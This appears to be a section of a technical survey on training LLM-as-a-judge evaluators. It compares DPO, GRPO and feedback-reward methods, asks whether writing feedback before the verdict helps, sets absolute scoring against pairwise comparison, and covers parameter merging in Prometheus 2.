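Rejection sampling throws the wrong judgments away. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses them by pairing a good judgment *g* with a bad one *b* of the same case. If *p* is the student's probability for a judgment and *p*₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, the loss is

−log σ(β [log(*p*(*g*)/*p*₀(*g*)) − log(*p*(*b*)/*p*₀(*b*))]).

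The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the student close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the good judgment becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Both judgments usually come from the same model and share much of its style, so improving the student's prose lowers the loss less than it does under imitation.

*Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a recent version of this training. The researchers first train the student on selected judgments with ordinary fine-tuning, then on pairs of better and worse judgments. They discard any case in which every readable judgment was wrong. If only the verdict decides which judgment is better, the feedback is again supervised indirectly. This method also scores the justification when ranking judgments, so two judgments with the same verdict can still form a pair.

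### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

In reinforcement learning, the student writes judgments throughout training and learns from the reward for each. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each pair of responses, the student writes a group of judgments, say eight. Each judgment gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six are right, the average reward is 0.75, so each right judgment is 0.25 above average and each wrong one is 0.75 below. Training makes every token in the right judgments more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the student learns nothing from that pair.

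In the earlier example, the verdict accounted for about 1% of the imitation loss. Here, it determines the direction of every token's update, including those in the feedback. A fluent phrase is rewarded only if it tends to appear in judgments that end with the correct verdict.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained two Llama models this way on 22,000 synthetic pairs. They made most of the pairs with the altered-request method from *Self-Taught Evaluators*, and for 5,000 mathematics problems the losing response had the wrong final answer. In their main recipe, they rewarded only the verdict. Extra rewards for the right format and penalties for wrong verdicts did not consistently improve results. The judgments settled at around 500 tokens and came to include criteria, comparisons and the evaluator's own reference answers, although the researchers gave the models no such text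 to copy.

An earlier evaluator, EvalPlanner, learned from the same pairs through two rounds of DPO, so it is a fair comparison for J1. On PPE, a benchmark that combines human votes with questions that have checkable answers, J1 beat EvalPlanner by 59.8% to 54.1% at 8 billion parameters and by 69.6% to 67.9% at 70 billion. On RewardBench the larger EvalPlanner was slightly ahead, 93.8% to 93.3%.

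Whitehouse and colleagues also compared J1 with Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate 800,000 reasoning texts from its R1 model. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 60.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, and the DeepSeek model scored 46.0%. This is weak evidence against imitating a teacher's judgments, because the texts were general reasoning and the DeepSeek model had no special training in judging.

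RM-R1 gives better evidence because Chen and colleagues tried imitation and reinforcement learning on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For imitation, they trained it on justifications that OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for about 8,700 known preferences. For reinforcement learning, they gave a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They instructed the evaluator to solve reasoning questions itself before judging the answers, and to write a rubric first for other questions.

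| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8% |
| Imitation only | 89.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 90.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 91.4% |

Reinforcement learning beat imitation by 1.8 points, but it also had more data, so the lead isn't purely due to the method. Starting with imitation added only 0.6 points, but it may be worth doing for stability. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the reward rose smoothly with this first step, whereas without it training became unstable near the end and the reward dropped sharply.

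DeepSeek-GRM, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), writes its own principles for each case and then a critique based on them. Its developers started from Gemma-2-27B. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, they fine-tuned it on 1.27 million examples, then used reinforcement learning on 237,000. In figures collected by Chen and colleagues, the version with only rejection-sampled fine-tuning scored 84.5% on RewardBench and 67.0% on RMB, and the final model, after reinforcement learning, scored 86.0% and 69.0%. The evaluator can also write several sets of principles and critiques for one case and vote on the result, with a second reward model to improve on simple voting.

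Recent work often keeps this order. *JudgePanel* (2026) first fine-tunes the judge on the deliberations of a panel of model judges, using only those that reached the right verdict. It then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards, and finally fine-tunes the judge on 200 to 500 examples to adapt it to a particular field.

### Rewarding the feedback as well

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how a reward for the verdict can miss a flaw in the feedback. Two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. An evaluator trained without the imitation stage prefers response A because its list is clear and comprehensive. RM-R1 gives accuracy the most weight and correctly picks B, partly because A lists "vision loss", which its feedback calls untypical of the disease. But vision loss is a recognised complication, because the disease can damage the retina. Chen and colleagues present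 this judgment as a success, and in training it would have earned the full reward despite the weak reason.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supervises the feedback with the short reasons people gave for their preferences. The same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the human reason. The student writes a judgment, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. In one story-writing case, the student gave a probability of 0.83 to naming originality as a criterion. The teacher, given a human reason that stressed verifiable facts, favored words such as "correctness" and "fidelity". Because the loss covers the whole judgment, the human reason supervises the verdict as well as the choice of criteria.

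Hong and colleagues found that this supervision falls disproportionately on the words that name and define criteria, which made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the loss. Ordinary imitation doesn't emphasize the points where a judge decides what matters, because it trains the student to match the teacher's exact wording throughout.

With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best version of the method averaged 82.5% on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% for reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. It gained most on subjective questions, such as chat (80.5% against 74.1%), and did worse on one of the two mathematics tests (84.2% against 87.4%). This version skipped the 70% of tokens at which the human reason most increased the teacher's certainty. With no tokens skipped, the average was 80.2%, no better than reinforcement learning. Skipping 30% or 50% raised it only to about 80.7%,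 so the overall advantage depends heavily on the share of tokens skipped.

EnGRICH, from October 2026, keeps the reward for the verdict and adds one for the feedback. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 60,000 pairs with a label for the better response, of which 12,000 also had written human critiques. From those critiques, a helper model learned to list the points that good feedback on a pair should cover. A second helper checks the evaluator's feedback against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With *m*, *u* and *e* for the three counts, the feedback's score is

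Keypoint-F1 = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

Feedback that gets three points right, leaves one out and gets one wrong has a Keypoint-F1 of 6/9, or 0.67. An error lowers the score more than an omission. The total reward is −1 for an unreadable judgment, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λ × Keypoint-F1 for a right one, where λ sets the weight of the feedback. Because a wrong verdict gets 0, the evaluator can't gain reward by making sensible points and then choosing the worse response.

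When every judgment in a group has the wrong verdict, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal. In EnGRICH, the evaluator then revises one of these judgments. It is shown the list of points and which ones the judgment missed or got wrong, but not the right verdict. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original judgment.

Li and colleagues compared several ways of training the same two models. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

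| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| DPO | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| GRPO, verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation made the smaller model worse than no training. Its data set of 12,000 pairs with critiques was smaller than the 60,000 pairs GRPO used, but this doesn't explain the poor result, because RC-GRPO reached 65.9 and 66.6 with the same 12,000 pairs. RC-GRPO rewarded right verdicts and feedback consistent with the human critique. Imitation trained the model to copy the human critiques, and a stronger model's longer feedback might have been easier to learn from.

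The reward for feedback improved the feedback. GPT-5.5 judged that Gemma's reasons largely failed to match the human critique in 17% of its correct verdicts with this reward and 26% without it. This measure favors EnGRICH because its training also used human critiques as the standard.

The gain in accuracy depends on the helper that lists the points. In the full method, the helper keeps learning during training, and its reward depends on whether its lists rank the evaluator's judgments correctly. When Li and colleagues froze the helper after its initial training, Gemma's average fell to 66.7, slightly below GRPO with no reward for feedback. EnGRICH also needs a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, which turned the human critiques into lists of points and labeled the first examples for the checker, so its judgments of what counts as a match still affect the reward.

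## Whether writing the feedback first improves the verdict

Most feedback-writing evaluators put the feedback before the verdict, on the theory that a model decides better after writing down its reasons. But a wrong remark in the feedback can also lead to a wrong verdict. Researchers have tested the effect of writing feedback first on evaluators fine-tuned to judge and on prompted judges, which are general models given instructions for judging but no special training in it. Results for one kind often don't carry over to the other.

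### How feedback can help or mislead

In an example from Li and colleagues, a user wants an email telling the family about flights booked for Thanksgiving. Both drafts give the dates, but Auto-J writes in its feedback that the second also includes questions about plans for meals and activities and has a more casual tone. It then chooses the second draft, as the human annotator did. Auto-J can use these observations when it generates its verdict, whereas an evaluator that gives only a verdict has to do the whole comparison before it generates its first word.

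In another of their examples, a user asks how to grill salmon, and the response is to cook it for 5 to 7 minutes on the first side and 3 to 4 on the second, until it flakes easily with a fork. Auto-J writes that cooking times are missing, then quotes them and calls them vague. It also writes that the response doesn't explain how to tell when the fish is done. It then rates the response 5 out of 10. Li and colleagues present this judgment as a good one because the feedback addresses what a novice cook needs, but at least two of the criticisms are wrong, and they may have lowered the rating.

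Both arguments fit into one formula. If *x* is everything the evaluator reads, *v* the feedback and *s* the verdict, then

*p*(*s* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*v* | *x*) × *p*(*s* | *x*, *v*), summed over all the feedback the evaluator might write.

In practice the evaluator writes only one *v*, and the verdict depends on which one it writes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator is right 60% of the time when it gives only a verdict. When it writes feedback first, it is right 80% of the time after an accurate assessment and 20% of the time after a mistaken one. If three-quarters of its assessments are accurate, it is right in 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of cases, so the feedback helps. If only half are accurate, it is right in 50% of cases, so the feedback hurts. The break-even point is two-thirds. On this reasoning, writing feedback first should improve the verdicts of good judges and worsen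 those of poor ones.

### Fine-tuned evaluators without the feedback

Kim and colleagues trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus to give scores without feedback. The table shows its correlation with GPT-4's scores.

| Test | Feedback, then score | Score only |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, seen rubrics | 0.860 | 0.668 |
| Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics | 0.847 | 0.673 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.457 | 0.413 |

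The loss is large on the in-distribution test and small on Vicuna Bench. Vicuna Bench has only 80 prompts, so chance may account for some of the 0.044 difference.

Li and colleagues tried the same thing with Auto-J and found no loss. A model trained on the same pairs to output only the decision agreed with people on 55.0% of the 1,392 test pairs, against 54.8% for Auto-J, a difference of about three pairs. A pair counted as agreement only if the model made the same choice as people in both orders of presentation. A test of this size could miss a real gain or loss of a point or two, but not a loss as large as the one on Feedback Bench. Auto-J also learned to rate single responses, which the decision-only model did not, so the feedback wasn't the only difference between them.

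An ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs as Auto-J agreed with people on 54.5% of comparisons. Its scores for single responses correlated with GPT-4's ratings at 0.39, compared with 0.57 for Auto-J. That gap may come from the training data rather than the feedback, because Auto-J had trained on 960 of GPT-4's ratings and the reward model had seen none.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison, in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They trained three kinds of model separately on the training data of JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. The first was the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, which generated its judgment as text. The second used the same Vicuna, prompts and training settings, but as a classifier that returned the verdict or score directly. The third was a classifier built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model about a twentieth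 of Vicuna's size.

| Model | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test (seen / unseen rubrics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, generating text | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 / 0.815 |
| Vicuna, classifier | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.846 / 0.831 |
| DeBERTa, classifier | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 / 0.813 |
| GPT-4-1106, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 / 0.743 |

Although the classifiers cannot write feedback, they did about as well as the generating model, except for DeBERTa on Auto-J's test. Huang and colleagues suggest that many of those examples exceeded DeBERTa's limit of 512 tokens.

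The three models' scores on the Prometheus test also correlated with one another at 0.95 to 0.98, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task, and they blame this for the poor results of fine-tuned judges on other tasks. The correlations suggest that all three models learned much the same pattern from the data. A model as small as DeBERTa could learn it, so the pattern probably doesn't require careful reasoning about each response.

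However, the paper doesn't say whether the generating model wrote feedback or only a verdict. This hardly matters for the JudgeLM and PandaLM data, because both formats put the verdict before the reasons, but it greatly affects how to interpret the results on the other two datasets. If the model wrote feedback first, the feedback brought little or no benefit. If it wrote only verdicts, the experiment compares two ways of producing a verdict and doesn't directly test whether feedback helps.

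### Why the results seem to conflict

The results of Huang and colleagues' classifier are hard to reconcile with the drop that Kim and colleagues found in the score-only Prometheus. The classifier, which wrote no feedback, reached 0.846 on seen rubrics and 0.831 on unseen ones. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of starting models, the Vicuna trained with feedback reached 0.860 and 0.829. The results are almost identical, though the two teams used different training settings and perhaps different versions of Vicuna. A model can therefore do well on Feedback Bench without writing feedback, and something other than the lack of feedback must have lowered the score-only Prometheus's results.

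The cause may be the way Prometheus produced its scores. Kim and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 1.0, so it picked each token at random according to the model's probabilities. When scores of 3 and 4 are about equally likely, an evaluator run this way can give the same input a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, whereas a classifier returns the same result every time.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for an ideal case. Let *y* be the reference score, *m* the average of the five possible scores weighted by the evaluator's probabilities, and *s* a score drawn at random from those probabilities. If the probabilities are accurate, *s* varies as much as *y* does, and the two have only *m* in common. Then

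correlation(*s*, *y*) = variance(*m*) / variance(*y*) = correlation(*m*, *y*)².

Random sampling squares the correlation, which makes it smaller. The score-only Prometheus got 0.668 and 0.673. The square roots of both are about 0.82, close to what the classifiers achieved. If Kim and colleagues had used the weighted average instead of a random draw, most of the gap might have disappeared.

The full Prometheus also sampled its text and still reached 0.860, which weakens this explanation. But sampling may have harmed it less. Kim and colleagues limited the model to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. With a single score token, this removes only the least likely scores. Over long feedback, it repeatedly removes unlikely wording, so the feedback may end up expressing the evaluator's most probable opinion before the model gives a score. Nobody seems to have tested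 this on Prometheus.

The test responses also differ. Feedback Bench, like the training data, consists of responses that GPT-4 wrote to match assigned scores, so a student that has learned from the feedback to look for deliberate flaws has an advantage there. The responses in Vicuna Bench and Auto-J's test are closer to those people use an evaluator to judge, and writing feedback helped little or not at all on them.

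Writing feedback first might help more with Prometheus's five-point scale than with Auto-J's choice between two responses, because the evaluator can go through the rubric's descriptions before choosing a number.

Removing the feedback also changes two things at once, because the student no longer learns from GPT-4's explanations and no longer writes its own before scoring. A student trained to give the score before the feedback would separate these effects, because it would still learn from the explanations but couldn't use its own feedback to choose the score. A proper test would compare three students trained from the same base model on the same examples: score only, score then feedback, and feedback then score. It would average each student's scores over many samples and compare them with human labels on responses from real models. If the two students trained on feedback did equally well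 and the score-only student did worse, the benefit would come from learning from the explanations, and users could skip the feedback when they needed only scores.

All of these evaluators learned by imitation, so the ablations may understate how much feedback can help newer evaluators such as J1 and RM-R1, whose training rewards feedback that leads to the right verdict.

### Explanations from prompted judges

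A prompted judge can be tested in both orders by changing only its instructions. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain before deciding, its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 75.2% on JudgeLM's test and from 64.4% to 70.0% on PandaLM's. GPT-4 gained less, going from 75.8% to 77.1% on PandaLM's test. The same request didn't help the fine-tuned JudgeLM and PandaLM, which still gave the verdict first, as they were trained to do. Their accuracy fell by less than one point. A user who wants feedback first from a fine-tuned evaluator may therefore need one trained in that order.

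Later results for prompted judges are less favorable. In *PRIMEAPE* (November 2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues tested twelve judges, from small open models to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their benchmark of 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose A, B or a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for the three possible verdicts so that the most common one doesn't dominate, and counted a missing or unreadable verdict as an error.

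Asking for a reason before each verdict raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points on average when the judge handled all five criteria in one call, but lowered it by 1.5 points when each criterion had its own call. The gain is doubtful evidence of better judgment. Three small models, which often failed to give a readable verdict, gained 7.0 points on average, and their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points. Much of their benefit may have come from finishing the task in the right format. Six of the other nine judges got worse, and the 1.4-point overall average implies that those nine lost about half a point on average.

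In separate calls, the loss was greatest for truthfulness, at 4.6 points. Safety lost 1.7 and relevance 1.3, while naturalness and overall quality barely changed. The large loss on truthfulness is surprising, because checking facts seems to require more reasoning than judging whether a text sounds natural. Ties may explain it. The annotators called 72% of pairs a tie on truthfulness, and the judges declared ties much less often than people did. A judge that has to write a paragraph about which response is more truthful may find some small difference and then name a winner instead of a tie. The reasons in separate calls were twice as long as those in joint calls (65 words against 33), which leaves more room to find such differences.

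The differences are small, and the researchers collected only one output from each judge per case. A single annotator labeled each pair, and a second person reviewed the choice. The results give good reason to doubt that explanations reliably help, but they are too weak to show that explanations do harm in general.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues reached a more positive result. Instead of using human labels, they checked whether a judge contradicted itself. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had the judge compare every pair in both orders. They then measured the share of pairs for which swapping the answers changed the outcome, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, without loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

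Feng and colleagues normally had judges explain their choice before giving a verdict. When they asked for only the verdict, most judges became less consistent, both on an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and on a hard set, with six answers from the same model. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3 and some other strong models were as consistent as before or more so.

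Consistency is useful, especially when a judge has to rank many answers, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer would pass both of these checks almost perfectly. An explanation could therefore make a judge more consistent without making it agree more with human preferences, so the results from PRIMEAPE and from Feng and colleagues can both be right.

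### Putting the verdict first when training a policy

A judge can also write feedback after the verdict, as JudgeLM does. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared the two orders by their effect on a policy, the model that learns from the judge's scores. The judges were two prompted models, the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the much stronger GPT-OSS-20B. Each judge read an answer to a medical or scientific question and decided whether it met each criterion on a list written for that question. The policy's reward was based on the weighted share of criteria met.

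The researchers used these rewards to train two small policies, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on four question sets. Two policies, two judges and four question sets gave 16 settings. Putting the verdict before the feedback produced the best policy in 12 of them, counting two ties. These 12 included all eight settings with the weaker judge but only four of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B.

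The size of the differences is more informative than the count. The table averages each judge's eight scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Judge's output | Judge: Qwen2.5-3B | Judge: GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, then verdict | 0.341 | 0.352 |
| Verdict only | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Verdict, then feedback | 0.359 | 0.353 |

With GPT-OSS-20B, the order of feedback and verdict made practically no difference. This model can reason before its visible output, so its verdict may have followed reasoning in every format. With Qwen2.5-3B, putting the verdict first raised scores by 0.018 on average. Most of that gain came from the smaller policy on the two science tests, where scores rose from 0.371 to 0.414 and from 0.302 to 0.346. Many of the other gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

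Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing feedback first can hurt a weak judge because inaccurate feedback can anchor its verdict. The break-even calculation above would also predict that the weaker judge loses most. But if the harm came only from bad feedback before the verdict, giving the verdict alone should work as well as giving it first and explaining later, since the judge decides before writing any reasons in both cases. In their table, however, verdict-then-feedback beat verdict-only by 0.010 with the weaker judge, more than half of its lead over feedback-first. The instruction to explain afterwards may change how the judge decides, or the difference may be noise.

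The researchers also checked the judges' verdicts against the majority vote of three stronger models. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. It also made the judges more lenient than giving feedback first, so they correctly marked more criteria as met but also marked more as met when they weren't. Greater leniency, as well as greater accuracy, might therefore help explain the better policies.

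When the researchers repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size, verdict first beat feedback first on three of four tests, by between 0.001 and 0.009. Feedback first was better by 0.035 on the fourth test, which covered medical questions, and this put it slightly ahead on average.

Zhang and colleagues' weak judge did worse when it wrote its explanation first, while many of Feng and colleagues' weaker judges became less consistent when they couldn't. These weak judges vary widely in ability, since Qwen3-30B is far more capable than Qwen2.5-3B. The tasks also differ. Feng and colleagues' judges compared two answers, and having to explain may make a judge consider both instead of favoring whichever comes first. Zhang and colleagues' judges checked one answer against one criterion, so there was no second answer to overlook, and giving only the verdict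 produced the most repeatable decisions. For a small prompted judge, verdict first is the better starting point when checking single criteria, and asking for the explanation first is worthwhile in pairwise comparison. Neither study included a fine-tuned evaluator in its comparison, so neither shows how changing the order would affect Prometheus or Auto-J.

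## Choosing between absolute scoring and pairwise comparison

People often use one format in place of the other, for example by scoring two responses and picking the one with the higher score. This works less well than one might expect because the two scores are often equal and an evaluator that learned only one format can fail badly in the other.

### What each format costs and gives

In their 2023 paper, Kim and colleagues called absolute scoring harder for the evaluator, which has nothing to compare the response with, but more practical for the user, who doesn't have to find a second response. Absolute scoring also takes only one call per response. Comparing every pair among *n* responses takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls, or twice that if the evaluator reads each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament or a sorting procedure needs fewer calls than comparing every pair.

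| Method | Calls for 16 responses |
|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | 16 |
| Knockout, both orders | 30 |
| Merge sort, both orders | up to 98 |
| Every pair, both orders | 240 |

The pairwise methods that use fewer comparisons depend on consistent verdicts. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes the known problems that a verdict can change with the order in which the responses are shown and that verdicts can form the loops described earlier. Sorting requires verdicts without loops, and in a knockout a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best response.

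Absolute scoring can produce ties that hide differences in quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives the example of four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the user has to pick at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74.

Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different scores, and the top-scoring response nearly always tied with another. Choosing the highest-scoring response gave 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would give. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but much of it came from differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose among responses to the same prompt.

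Landesberg then tried both formats on the same 7,000 pairs. When GPT-5 scored the responses separately, its scores tied in 59.8% of pairs and captured 21.1% of the possible improvement. When it compared the responses directly, it called a tie in only 3.9% of pairs and captured 61.2% of the possible improvement. The gain was less reliable when comparisons were used to pick the best of four responses on a limited budget.

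*PersEvalBench* (2026) found that absolute scoring failed mainly by producing ties. Five evaluators judged 403 pairs in which one response used a user's history appropriately and the other did not. On a five-point scale, the appropriate response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and scored lower in about 1%. Breaking the ties at random would raise accuracy to about 81%. Direct comparison reached 89.0%, so it also detected some differences that the scores missed.

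Unlike the pairs in that test, many real pairs have no right answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave paired responses scores that differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When asked to choose, both models still named winners, but on many questions with almost no score gap, the winner changed from one run to the next. Landesberg similarly found that when GPT-5 had scored two responses equally, its direct comparisons were right for 66.3% of pairs with a small difference in quality and 94.1% of those with a large one. Prometheus 2 cannot declare a tie, so when two responses are equally good, its choice carries no information, even if its feedback is persuasive.

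### Scales that move and positions that win

A score also depends on who gives it. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 judgments to measure how reliably judges can rank systems, where a system is a model with a particular prompt setup. Let σ²ₛ be the variance between systems' average scores and σ²ₛⱼ the variance that arises because judges disagree about particular systems. With one judge and unlimited test prompts, reliability approaches

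σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ).

Adding prompts doesn't raise this limit. A judge that overrates a system will also overrate it on new prompts, so only adding judges can average out the error. For absolute scoring on MT-Bench prompts, the limit with six current judges was 0.798, just under the conventional threshold of 0.8. For pairwise comparison in both orders, it was 0.986 in a test with 11 systems.

The scoring setup also matters. When Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers on identical prompts, the share of score variance that came from the systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. A team that changes its evaluator or edits its rubric therefore can't treat a rise in the average score from 3.8 to 4.0 as an improvement in the responses. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the same judge evaluates both responses together, but it doesn't show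 how good either response is, so a bad response can still win against a worse one.

Pairwise comparison has its own bias, because the order of the responses affects the judge's verdict. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge read its response first. At that rate, if one of two equally good systems always went first and there were no ties, it would win 54.3% of the time and the other 45.7%. That false lead of 8.6 points is 1.23 times the median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected.

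### Asking for a format the evaluator never learned

Huang and colleagues ran four released evaluators on one another's test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. Prometheus had learned only to score single responses, so they tested it on pairs in two ways. They first asked it to compare the responses directly, then had it score each response and compared the scores.

| Evaluator | JudgeLM pairs | PandaLM pairs | Auto-J pairs | Scoring, unseen rubrics (correlation) |
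|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-13B, comparing directly | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each response | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.869 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.384 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.386 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.591 |

On JudgeLM's test, Prometheus did worse than random guessing when it compared two responses directly. Guessing among the first response, the second and a tie would be right about a third of the time. Prometheus had learned to end every judgment with a number from 1 to 5, and it probably often did so here too. Scoring each response separately more than doubled its accuracy, to 54.2%, but JudgeLM was still far more accurate.

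Evaluators trained on pairwise comparison can also fail at absolute scoring. JudgeLM and PandaLM learned from pairs, and their scores for single responses correlated with the reference scores at less than 0.39, below the 0.450 of Llama-2-Chat-13B, which had no evaluator training. The base models differ, so this comparison is rough, but learning to compare does not seem to have taught these two to score usefully. Auto-J, which learned both formats, did not fail this way in any column of the results.

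### Resampling until the scores differ

Kim and colleagues had already dealt with ties in 2023, when they tested Prometheus on HHH Alignment, a set of 221 response pairs labeled for helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and other qualities. They scored each response separately at a temperature of 1.0 and repeated this until one scored higher. Prometheus-13B picked the response that people preferred in 79.2% of pairs, compared with 73.8% for Llama-2-Chat-13B without evaluator training and 88.7% for GPT-4. The researchers say comparing Prometheus with models built for ranking isn't entirely fair, and that they only wanted to see whether training on single scores would carry over to choosing between two responses.

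An invented example shows what the repetition does. Suppose the evaluator would give two responses these scores:

| Score | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4.2 |
| Response B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 3.8 |

The most likely score is 4 for both. In one round, A scores higher 45% of the time, B scores higher 13% of the time, and they tie in the remaining 42%. If the user repeats the round until the scores differ, A wins with probability

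0.45 / (0.45 + 0.13) = 78%.

Repeated sampling takes 1.7 rounds on average, or about 3.4 calls. It does reveal a preference that the tied scores hid, but the weaker response still wins more than one time in five. Comparing the average scores, 4.2 and 3.8, would pick A every time. If both responses had identical score probabilities, repeated sampling would pick a winner at random, and the result would look like a judgment.

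Li and colleagues broke ties differently when they used Auto-J to pick the best of several responses. Among responses with equal ratings, they chose the one for which Auto-J's output had the highest probability. This needs no extra calls, but it measures Auto-J's confidence in its output rather than the quality of the response, so of two responses rated 4, one that clearly deserves a 4 could beat one that nearly got a 5.

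### Merging two evaluators into one

For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues wanted a single model that could do both jobs. The obvious method is joint training, in which one model learns from both kinds of data. They instead trained two copies of the same base model, one on the Feedback Collection to score and the other on the Preference Collection to compare, and then combined their parameters. If θ_d stands for the parameters of the scoring model and θ_p for those of the comparing model, the simplest merge is

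θ = αθ_d + (1 − α)θ_p.

When α is 0.5, a parameter that is 0.20 in one model and 0.30 in the other becomes 0.25. The merged model is no larger than either original, and each judgment still takes one call.

The researchers chose a variant called DARE-Linear, which works on the changes that training made to the base model θ₀. It sets a random share of these changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it removes half of them, it doubles the others. With *D* for this operation, the merge is

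θ = θ₀ + α*D*(θ_d − θ₀) + (1 − α)*D*(θ_p − θ₀).

DARE-Linear merging assumes that many of the weight changes from fine-tuning are redundant. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it improved only slightly on plain averaging. Mean correlation over four scoring tests rose from 0.652 to 0.660, and mean accuracy over four pairwise tests rose from 78.1% to 78.4%. The paper lists plain averaging as the method for this model, but the scores reported for Prometheus 2 match the DARE-Linear results.

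The printed formulas may also mislead anyone repeating the work. Without *D*, the equation above reduces to plain averaging, because the two copies of θ₀ cancel. Kim and colleagues print that same equation for another method, task arithmetic, yet report a mean correlation of 0.582 for it. They must have used weights different from the printed ones.

The main comparison uses two base models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. Correlations are measured against GPT-4-1106's scores and accuracies against human choices, and each is averaged over three tests.

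| Training | Mistral: scoring | Mistral: pairs | Mixtral: scoring | Mixtral: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Scoring only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparing only | | 72.6% | | 75.4% |
| Joint | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Compared with training on scores alone, joint training made both models worse at scoring, while merging made them better. Training Mixtral only to score also cut its accuracy on pairwise comparisons by about 10 points, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues found for Prometheus.

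The merged Mistral's mean correlation of 0.624 may be slightly too high. It includes a correlation of 0.659 on FLASK, but the paper's main results give 0.617 for the same model and test. This could be a copying error, since the larger merged model also has 0.659, though the two tables also give different FLASK values for the untrained Mistral. Using 0.617 lowers the mean to 0.610, still well above the alternatives.

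The advantage of merging is doubtful for Mistral in pairwise comparison. The merged model beat the joint one by only 0.4 points on average, and on HHH Alignment it scored 74.7% against the joint model's 80.1%. The case for merging is stronger for absolute scoring, and for the larger model.

### Why merging might work

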